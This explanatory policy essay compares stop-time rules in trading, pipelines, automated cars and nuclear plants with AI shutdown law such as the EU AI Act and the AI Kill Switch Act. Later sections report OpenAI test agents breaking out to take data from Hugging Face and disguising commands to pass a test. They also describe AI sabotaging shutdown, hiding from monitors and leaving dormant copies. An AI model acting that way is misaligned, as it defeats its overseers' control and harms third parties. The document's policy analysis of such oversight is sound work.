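Firms in the European Union that trade by algorithm must monitor their programs while they run. Since January 2018, the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has limited the time for detection by requiring real-time alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event." The alerts are meant to reveal unexpected activity by an algorithm and signs of disorderly trading.

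The five-second limit for alerts reflects what computers can do, whereas the time limits in a chemical plant reflect how soon a tank would overflow. The sister regulation for trading venues, on EUR-Lex, says alerts must be as close to instant as technology allows, and therefore arrive within five seconds. That can still be too slow to prevent a loss. At the average rate of Knight Capital's faulty trades, five seconds would have added about $12 million of unwanted positions, six times the account's limit.

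After the alert, the firm must act "as soon as possible", but the regulation sets no time limit. Other requirements are meant to speed up the response. The trader in charge and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both watch the trading, so the decision to stop does not rest only with the person who profits from carrying on. The firm must test whether people with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. It must also be able to trace every order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible, and record who made and who approved every material software change. These records should shorten diagnosis, which also has no deadline.

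The same regulation allows much more time for alerts about market manipulation, such as placing orders only to mislead other traders. These alerts are due by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people have to do some of the work. A flood of orders is visible at once, but manipulation may look like ordinary trading until somebody compares many orders.

It is hard to tell how much the five-second limit has contributed to safety. The alerts, order limits and emergency shutdown powers all became compulsory on the same day, so a later fall in trading accidents could be due to any of them. Firms also have little reason to publicise a faulty program they stopped early.

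### Halting a market at a preset price

US stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which stop trading at preset thresholds so that nobody has to make the decision during a crisis. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3:25 p.m.

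The market reached the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and their industry advisers, gives the time of each halt to the second. On 16 March the halt came at 9:30:01 a.m., one second after the market opened and before most of the 500 shares had started trading.

Software checked the index every second and halted more than 9,000 shares and funds. The futures exchange CME did not receive the same data feed, so its staff halted trading by hand after hearing about the breach on a conference call. The New York Stock Exchange had opened the call before the index had fallen 7%, but the manual halt still took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts changed hands. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came through after the halts.

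The MWCB Working Group, whose members run the circuit breakers or trade under them, concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. All the S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then became less volatile. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are often most unstable, so prices might have settled without them. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices moved more and trading cost more just after the reopening, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen hardest. It concluded that the halts were stabilising overall.

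### Selling before the halt

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain it with a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Investors cannot sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so fewer of them want to own shares when the halt begins. The price has to fall further to attract buyers, which makes the halt more likely.

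The researchers tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from the MIT business school where Chen teaches. As the market came closer to the threshold, prices swung more widely, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. These changes fit the model, but frightening news could also cause some of them.

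The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 before turning back, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before that month's halts. Neither result is conclusive, because there is very little evidence from close to a threshold. In the years the group studied after exchanges adopted the current price bands for single shares, the index fell by 6% or more on only five days, all in March 2020. A magnet effect can also push the market down without taking it all the way to a threshold.

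China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news. Chen told Vereckey that a more volatile market needs a wider threshold. He also saw no obvious dysfunction in the US market in March 2020, so he thinks it would probably have managed without its halts.

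*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, proposes halting trading when prices become too volatile, rather than when they fall by a set percentage. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect. Chen would look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. Either signal might separate a panic from a justified fall better than the size of the fall does, but traders would find it harder to check than a percentage.

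### Thirty years of changing the number

US exchanges have repeatedly changed their thresholds for halting trading since adopting them in 1988, after a one-day fall of more than 22%. The first threshold was originally a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage. Exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points in 1997, but that October it stopped the market after a fall of only 4.54%, and the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, prices fell further, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed the market for the day. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the thresholds were much too low and that selling may have increased because the index was close to the second one.

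In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. The exchanges then lowered the threshold to 7%. They also shortened the halts to 15 minutes, from an hour or two in 1988.

After the flash crash, regulators added limits for individual shares. At first, trading in a share paused for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, this halted trading in large companies too often, sometimes because of a single mistaken trade. The current system sets a band around the average price of the last five minutes, generally 5% either way for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. If the price reaches the edge of the band and traders don't bring it back inside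 within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

Moise examined these pauses from January to April 2020. The price moved back towards its earlier level after 76% of the pauses for large companies and 79% of those for smaller ones, which suggests that most followed a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers. The 15 seconds were supposed to deal with such shortages, so she recommends a longer period for smaller companies. The pauses may still have helped investors who would otherwise have sold at a bad price. Trading became more expensive afterwards, although the shares that paused may already have been in more trouble. She credits the circuit breakers with preventing crashes, but nobody can observe what the market would have done without them.

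Halting one security can also disturb others linked to it. On one day in August 2015, limits on single securities triggered more than 1,000 halts in 327 exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share), according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*.

### Kill switches and valves

Unlike a circuit breaker, which stops the whole market, a *kill functionality* stops one firm. Under *General Organisational Requirements*, a trading firm must be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure," some or all of its unfilled orders. Cancelling them does not undo completed trades, and a faulty program could keep sending new orders, so the firm must also have arrangements for shutting down the program without disrupting the market. It must review and test its emergency arrangements every year, and check that its controls can handle twice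 the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

The regulation also requires the system to switch itself off after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated person turns it on again. Each firm chooses the number. A low limit interrupts normal trading and a high one allows larger losses, but in either case the system can stop before anyone has found the fault.

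US pipeline rules set a time limit for actuation. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) requires operators of most new or entirely replaced pipelines at least six inches wide to install valves that close automatically or by remote control, or equivalent technology. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2022) summarises the rule as requiring operators to close the valves after a rupture "as soon as practicable, but no more than 30 minutes after rupture identification". *PHMSA Rupture Mitigation Valve Rule*, a summary by the engineering consultancy Structural Integrity, adds that operators must maintain the valves and hold drills to make sure they can meet the limit. The rule sets no fixed limit for evaluating a suspected rupture, which operators must do "as soon as possible".

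Two accidents in 2010 prompted the rule, and both would have met the limit if the time were counted from when the operator learned of the rupture. At Marshall, the staff closed remote-controlled valves within about a minute of learning that the pipe had ruptured, but this was more than 17 hours after the rupture. PHMSA writes that the delay made those valves "essentially useless". At San Bruno, California, a gas pipeline exploded at 6:11 p.m., killing eight people, and a member of the public phoned the emergency services within a minute. The company confirmed at 7:25 that its pipeline had failed and had isolated it by 7:46, 21 minutes after the confirmation. By then, gas had fed the fire for 95 minutes.

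PHMSA also gives a stricter account of San Bruno, in which the company's monitoring systems identified the rupture at the start and the company missed the limit by 65 minutes. The result depends on whether a rupture counts as identified when a signal reaches the control room or when staff accept what the signal means. Remote-controlled valves would at least have avoided the drive to the site, where the crew arrived more than an hour after the explosion.

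Under the rule, operators must contact the local emergency call centre as soon as they learn of a *potential* rupture, without waiting for confirmation. At Marshall, this would have connected the control room's alarms with residents' calls about a smell of oil.

PHMSA estimates that the rule costs $5.9 million a year and does not quantify the benefits. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented one spill as expensive as Marshall's, about $1 billion by PHMSA's estimate, every 170 years. But Marshall's pipeline already had the valves, so the saving would have to come from identifying ruptures faster. The rule took effect in October 2022, and PHMSA amended it in June 2024 after a court case. It covers only new and replaced lines, so it will probably take many years for enough of them to rupture to show whether response times have improved.

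### Giving people time to respond

Some rules require the machine to keep control until a person can take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, revised with effect from January 2023, covers cars that keep to their lane without constant supervision by the driver. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. If the driver does not take over within ten seconds, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, usually by slowing to a stop. It may begin the manoeuvre earlier if it has a severe fault.

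Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in the experiments, but the slowest drivers needed longer, so the automatic stop is essential. The 2022 revision raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). At that speed the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds, compared with 167 metres at the original limit of 60 km/h. It has to keep driving safely over that distance, and it may then stop on a fast road, where stopping is also dangerous.

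The car must also stop whatever the driver was doing on its displays as soon as it issues the demand, according to UNECE. This does not prevent the driver from using a handheld phone, which slowed takeovers by more than a second in the experiments.

Nuclear designers allow much more time. Design standards commonly assume that operators do nothing useful early in an accident, often for the first ten or thirty minutes, so automatic equipment has to keep the reactor safe until then. Like the ten-second limit, this puts the duty on the equipment instead of requiring people to think faster. Operators can still damage the reactor by interfering with that equipment, as they did with the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island.

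### What a rule can put a number on

| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Limit | Part without a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading alerts | Sign of disorderly trading | Alert within 5 seconds | Diagnosis, decision and shutdown |
| US price bands | Price reaches the edge of its band | Pause after 15 seconds | Finding out why the price moved |
| US pipeline valves | Operator identifies a rupture | Valves closed within 30 minutes | Identifying the rupture |
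| UN lane-keeping rules | Car demands a takeover | Driver has 10 seconds before the car acts | Car's recognition that it needs help |
| Nuclear design standards | Accident begins | No reliance on operators, often for 10 to 30 minutes | Operators' diagnosis after that |

None of these rules sets a deadline for working out what is wrong. A regulator can time a valve or send a test message through an exchange's systems, as the US exchanges do four times a year. Diagnosis is harder to test because staff will recognise a fault they have rehearsed, but the next real one may be unfamiliar.

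The price bands avoid this difficulty by stopping trading whatever the cause. They rely on a public signal that software can compare with a threshold. The threshold doesn't have to be exactly right, since the US market kept working through several changes to its thresholds, but a mistake has to be minor enough for regulators to correct afterwards. An unnecessary five-minute pause in one share usually does little harm, but shutting down a gas pipeline by mistake in winter could leave thousands of homes without heating, which is a good reason to ask for some confirmation first.

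Starting the 30-minute limit at confirmation also has a drawback, because an operator can be slow to accept that a pipe has ruptured without breaking the limit. A regulator could instead require a pause by default, with the 30 minutes running from the first alarm. At Marshall, that rule would have closed the valves by about 6:30 p.m. on the first evening, and the company would have had to reopen them before restarting the line the next morning.

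## Which stages AI law can shorten

US pipeline operators must close their valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture, but Perez's survey of AI law describes no rule that sets a time limit in minutes or hours for halting a running AI system. He compared forty instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it.

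Three of the seven apply to the running system itself: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and a Korean law on information technology. The other four apply to a service or to one customer's use of it. Under California's AI Transparency Act, for example, a company has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

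At least four of the seven rules took effect only in 2026, while the median incident in Perez's collection dates from 2024. The collection therefore cannot show whether the new rules shorten any stage.

Perez sorted the provisions by who has to act and what they have to halt, while the table below sorts the main texts by stage. It includes California's SB 53, a 2025 law on reporting serious incidents with the most advanced models. It also includes SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down.

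| Text | Detection | Diagnosis | Decision | Actuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs; users must monitor | Users keep logs for six months | Company using the system must suspend use if it sees a risk | Stop function required, no time limit |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | — | — | Any central government agency may demand it | Government only recommends building it |
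| Vietnam's Law on AI | Incident reports | — | Agencies may require suspension | Companies must suspend or recall after a serious incident |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | — | — | — |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | — | — | Developer states its conditions for a shutdown in advance | Full shutdown must be possible "promptly" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incident reports in 15 days | Company keeps model and records after an order | Secretary may order a halt after an incident | Stop function required, no time limit |

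### Detection

The EU AI Act's strictest duties cover *high-risk* systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, and do not apply yet. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. Deployers are therefore most likely to notice failures that the provider foresaw. OpenAI did not test its GPT-4o update for flattery, so it probably would not have told customers to look for it. These duties would not have covered ChatGPT or Grok in most uses, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

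Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and notice anomalies. The experiments on people supervising agents suggest that this requirement will achieve little if it only puts a person in front of a screen. A law could instead require automatic monitors and set a time limit for their alerts, as the EU's five-second rule for trading firms does, but someone would first have to define a measurable sign of failure.

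Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents to the government. The EU allows between two and fifteen days, depending on the kind of incident. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so these rules do not help the company detect incidents sooner. They can shorten the time before anyone else knows, which was typically 70 days in Manifold Security's list of agent incidents.

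OpenAI's first alert about its agents came on 27 June 2026. If the alert had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents took data from Hugging Face. A 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 12 July, the day after the first leak. The alert may not have counted, because both states' definitions exclude deceptive behaviour in a test designed to produce it.

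Perez points out that neither California nor New York specifies what the office receiving a report should do with it. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and publishes only an anonymised summary each year. Another company whose system has the same fault might therefore not be warned, much as other nuclear plants were not warned after the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse.

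Perez would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see a developer's evidence. The developer designs the tests, interprets the results and loses money if the system stops. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but these commitments are voluntary. METR learned a great deal from six days at OpenAI, but the visit came after the attack, so it is weak evidence that evaluators would have noticed the agents sooner.

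Employees can also give early warnings. California and Connecticut forbid developers of advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These laws would probably protect someone who reported agents breaking out of a test, but not a tester who thought a chatbot's tone was slightly off.

### Diagnosis

No law in Perez's survey sets a deadline for finding the cause, but a law can require companies to keep the evidence. Under the EU Act, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum covers a fault found after 70 days, but not one that stays hidden for more than a year, as the BRICKSTORM intruders typically did.

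A log of what a system did may also omit what the company changed, so users of Claude Code could not trace its decline on their own. The EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document relevant changes, but those records help only if engineers can find the right entry during an incident.

Stopping a system can destroy evidence. Perez notes that cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots already require providers to store the records when they limit or stop a service over a major security threat.

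The evidence may be split between two companies, as it was between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act does not cover what they owe each other when the system has to be stopped, and Perez found no instrument that does.

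The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill from November 2026, would create a federal board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could recommend changes but not enforce them, and a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Its findings could help companies recognise later failures of the same kind, as the NTSB's reports do, but would come too late to speed up diagnosis of the failure under investigation.

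### Decision

A law can shorten the decision stage by settling beforehand who decides and how much evidence is enough. The EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

That leaves the judgement to a company that may profit from carrying on while others bear most of the harm. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgement. One is a temporary power in Vietnam over systems already running when its law took effect. The other is Korea's emergency shutdown.

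In Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The decision should be quick, because the agency does not have to find a breach of the law or know what went wrong. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no institution is responsible for using it. An agency that has never practised using the power would first have to work out whom to contact.

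European authorities have stronger powers but longer deadlines. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, the national authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The European Commission may require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no authority may use the stop function that Article 14 requires in each high-risk system.

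None of the seven binding instruments, as Perez describes them, includes a pause by default. California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, came closest. If a user of a companion chatbot twice showed credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator working for the company had reviewed the conversation. The user would not have received further harmful replies during the review, although a lonely user in a crisis might have been worse off without the conversation.

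Some researchers want to build a similar rule into the processors that run AI models. The processors would work only while they held a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically, so a system would stop if nobody renewed the licence. With weekly renewal, a model would run for another three and a half days on average after officials decided not to renew. That is slow for an emergency stop, but the method would work even if the company running the model did not cooperate.

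### Actuation

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. The article does not define a safe state or limit how long the halt may take. In Korea, the government may recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function but cannot require it, so an agency could demand a shutdown that the company has no way to carry out.

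SB 1047 was more exact about what had to stop. Developers would have had to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a means of shutdown in some circumstances.

As Perez describes them, neither Article 14 nor SB 1047 sets a time that a regulator could measure in a drill. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard includes a question for its developers about how long a rollback takes to reach every place the system runs. A law could turn that question into a test. The regulator would name a harmless model on an ordinary working day, and the company would withdraw it and record when the last server or reseller stopped accepting requests for it.

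For AI agents, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent:

- the model that generates its instructions
- its connections to tools and other services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors
- the power supply

Suppose a faulty agent issues refunds through a payment service. If the developer switches off the model, the payment service may still carry out refunds already ordered. If the payment service blocks the agent, the agent may try another way to pay. Different firms usually control the model and the payment service, and Perez found no law that coordinates a halt at several such points.

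He also found no instrument that specifies who may restart a system, or on what evidence. Such a rule would have mattered when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

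The bill also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring milder steps when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model, disable one ability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Such options could shorten the decision, because managers will probably agree sooner to turn off one feature than a whole service.

The Secretary could order a halt once a *covered incident* has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

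- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires serious harm, so the Secretary could sometimes act early. But someone has to detect the incident first, and a system that successfully hides from its monitors gives them no sign that the third kind has happened. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding that an incident has occurred.

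After an order, the company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model and its records, notify users, and confirm that it has complied. The bill sets no time limit for the halt itself. Anthropic needed about four hours to withdraw two models under the government's June order, and regulators could use that as a starting point for a limit. A longer limit might suit a model that controls machinery.

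Ignoring an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system, or $20 million a day, might lose more by stopping it than by paying the fine. The government could impose a fine only after giving notice and a chance for a hearing, though it could also go to court.

The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Anadolu Agency, its emergency powers mostly cover behaviour outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and the agents ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that an agent on the open internet has left the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled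 environment. Congress could settle the question by covering any system that reaches computers outside the test.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so he could reintroduce the bill in a friendlier House.

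### When the system may be working against the stop

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different responses depending on whether an AI system resists. If people lose control because many systems interact faster than they can follow, he recommends preset circuit breakers that act automatically and are quick to reset. These would remove the decision stage, as stock market halts do.

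Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly tough measures against a system that deliberately works against people, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because the system may have left dormant copies that start again when the restrictions end.

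Choosing between the two responses requires a diagnosis, but Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands while trying to pass a test, and officials could have argued for days about whether the agents were adversarial. They could avoid the argument by tripping the circuit breaker immediately and treating the system as adversarial only when deciding whether to restart it.

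Gruetzemacher also wants societies to prepare for large shutdowns, for example by making food and medicine supplies less dependent on computer networks. This could speed up the decision to stop. In the earlier stop-or-wait example, if a needless stop costs $1 million, an operator should stop once the chance of a real fault exceeds two thirds. If preparation cuts that cost to $100,000, the threshold falls to one in six. The framework is an argument from crisis management and is not based on trials.

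### Objections to a mandatory switch

One objection to stop switches is that they are useless if nobody knows to press them. This objection is strong for chatbots and degraded models, where detection or diagnosis has usually taken longest. Perez describes a case where even visible danger was not enough to make people press one. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

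It is weaker for agents. OpenAI needed ten days after its third alert to shut down every version of the research model. Perez's incidents also support this, since most of the agentic systems that nobody could stop lacked the technology for it, but few of them were software agents. A law could also require monitoring as well as the switch, as the EU Act does for high-risk systems.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that companies will treat a legal minimum as all they need to do, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". He gives no example from AI. According to Perez, the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not commit them to being able to stop a running model, so a legal minimum would demand more than they have promised. They may do more than they publish,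 however, as Anthropic's quick shutdown in June suggests. A regulator could weaken the effect Thierer predicts by publishing each company's time in the drill, which would give customers a reason to prefer the fastest.

Congress can also turn a federal minimum into a ceiling by forbidding states to go further. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new incident reporting and outside audit requirements on AI developers, Broadband Breakfast reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws, but there is no new bill text so far. Lieu says he would reject a federal ceiling.

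Reason also reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to one incident, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

Governments may also stop a system by mistake or to serve their own interests. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who may use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Thierer considers such a power over an information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused. Congress abandoned a similar plan for the internet in 2010, partly because of concerns about free speech.

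The AI Kill Switch Act includes some safeguards against mistaken orders. An order must be proportionate, and the Secretary has to report it to Congress. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and should have an answer within five days, though silence counts as a refusal. It may also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order stays in force during these reviews, so a mistaken one could last for weeks.

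Perez would require officials to give reasons for each order and state the conditions for restarting. The order would expire after a short time unless officials showed again that it was necessary. If a needless shutdown costs a company and its customers $5 million a day, a three-day expiry limits the loss to $15 million, while a shutdown lasting 19 days, as long as Fable was offline, would cost $95 million. But a short expiry could end a justified order too soon if officials are slow to renew it. Perez adds that systems must verify who sent a stop command, since an impostor could otherwise shut down a hospital's software.

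Nobody has good figures on how often governments stop systems needlessly. The AI Incident Database catalogues harm from AI, so it would generally omit the shutdown of a harmless system. A law requiring officials to publish the reasons for each order, and later report whether the alarm was justified, would begin to provide those figures.
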